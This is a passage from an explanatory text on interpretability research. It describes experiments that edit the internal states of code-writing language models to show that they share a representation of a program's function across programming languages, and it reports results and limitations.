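Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by changing that information inside the model and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Lampinen and colleagues did this with their small network by subtracting the vector predicted for lists without a feature from the one predicted for lists with it, then adding or subtracting multiples of the difference. This reversed the network's answer about that feature for every test list and left its answer about the other feature unchanged, except when the edit was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller edit than the easy one. A feature that accounted for about a twentieth of the variance therefore fully controlled one of the network's two outputs.

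In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to current models that write code. Each prompt began with a description of a task and ended with the same formatting instruction. After a model had read the whole prompt, the researchers blocked its access to the description. To write the right program, the model had to rely on whatever information about the task had reached the vectors of the formatting instruction.

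The researchers screened 26 models on 310 tasks and found that the models best at coding still wrote many correct programs under this restriction. They chose the top three, which were Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B. They also added RWKV7-13.3B, which carries information forward in a single running state. The control was Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code.

Suppose a prompt asks for a Rust function that adds up the digits of a number, and the researchers want the model to write one that multiplies them. They calculate an edit from prompts in the other languages:

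> Δ = average over other languages of [state for digit product − state for digit sum]
>
> edited state = state for digit sum in Rust + Δ

If the model represents function and language separately, subtracting one state from the other removes what is specific to each language. The edit contains nothing from a Rust prompt. If it works, the model writes a Rust program that returns 24 rather than 9 for the input 234.

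The main experiment used ten languages and four functions: the sum of a number's digits, their product, the sum of their squares, and the count of even digits. Python was a source of edits but never the target, because the models write Python by default. An edit succeeded only if the new program passed six unit tests and had the intended property, such as the right language. Each condition had 36 trials, except those involving strategy (recursion or iteration), which had 72.

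In the four main models, edits to function and language calculated in other contexts generally had most of the effect of edits calculated in the same context. When the researchers started with a prompt that named neither a function nor a language and added an edit for each, the models usually wrote the chosen function in the chosen language. Setting function, language and strategy together was much less reliable. None of this worked in Pythia, so the edits do not succeed in every language model. But this failure is weak evidence about how Pythia represents programs, because a model that codes poorly could fail for many other reasons.

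Two further experiments measured how far the states transfer. In the first, a model read one program in one language. The researchers then copied the model's state into a prompt with no example and asked for the same function in a different language. They counted only the cases where the state had already been enough for the model to write the program without access to the example (for RWKV-7, the cases it solved with access). In the second, they calculated an edit for a modification, such as doubling the result, and applied it to a function, language and wording that they had not used to calculate the edit.

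| Model | Correct program after copying the state | Correct program after the modification |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV-7 13B | 307 of 307 | 111 of 160 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 173 of 177 | 88 of 160 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 248 of 260 | 71 of 160 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 263 of 282 | 48 of 160 |

Without the copied state, no model wrote the right function, and random edits never worked in either experiment. The selection raises the success rates in the first column. For Qwen, only 177 of 360 cases qualified, so its success rate across all 360 was 48%. The second column reports a harder test, in which most of the edits failed in both Gemma models.

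The copied state was not simply a stored copy of the program, at least in the Gemma and Qwen models. When the prompt asked for the same language as the example, these models repeated the example word for word in 114 of 120 cases if they could see it, but in only one case if they had just the copied state. Even so, 80 of the 120 programs they wrote from the copied state were correct. RWKV-7 reproduced the example exactly from the copied state in 35 of 40 cases, so its state may hold something closer to the text.

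Function, language and strategy were not perfectly separate either. A strategy edit taken from Haskell sometimes produced Java written in a Haskell-like style. Edits also worked less often when Christensen and colleagues worded the source and target prompts differently, so the states contain some trace of the wording.

RSA on the same states might have shown that the Rust and Java versions of a digit sum are close together, but it could not have shown whether this closeness affects the code the model writes. The edits show that it does, because changing the part of the state associated with function changes what the program computes, and the same change works in a language that was not used to calculate it. For these models and tasks, that is good evidence that the models use a representation of function that several programming languages share. It does not settle the older dispute about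 whether such a representation amounts to understanding.

Distance is also an imperfect guide to the effect of an edit. When Christensen and colleagues moved Gemma-4-31B's state gradually from one function towards another, the model kept writing the original function until the state reached a certain point, then switched to the other function. Near that point, it often produced invalid code.

A failed edit is weak evidence that a model lacks such a representation. In Mistral-Small-3.2, edits to the shared ending mostly failed, perhaps because the information is stored elsewhere in the model. Christensen and colleagues showed that this can happen, using two small transformers trained on an artificial language. Both predicted the next token almost perfectly. Combined edits to function and language succeeded 99% of the time in the transformer that could attend back only eight tokens, but 9%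 of the time in the one that could attend back over the whole text. In the second transformer, little of the information was stored where the researchers made their edits, which is why most of them failed.

The evidence also comes from very short programs. The main experiment used four functions that the models could already write without access to the description. When the researchers added instructions to a prompt, Gemma-4-31B needed a longer ending to store them. For complex programs, it probably has to reread the description as it writes.

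This method depends on running code, since it uses unit tests to check whether an edit changed the program's function. It also requires a model that generates programs, so it does not work on an encoder-only model such as CodeBERT.
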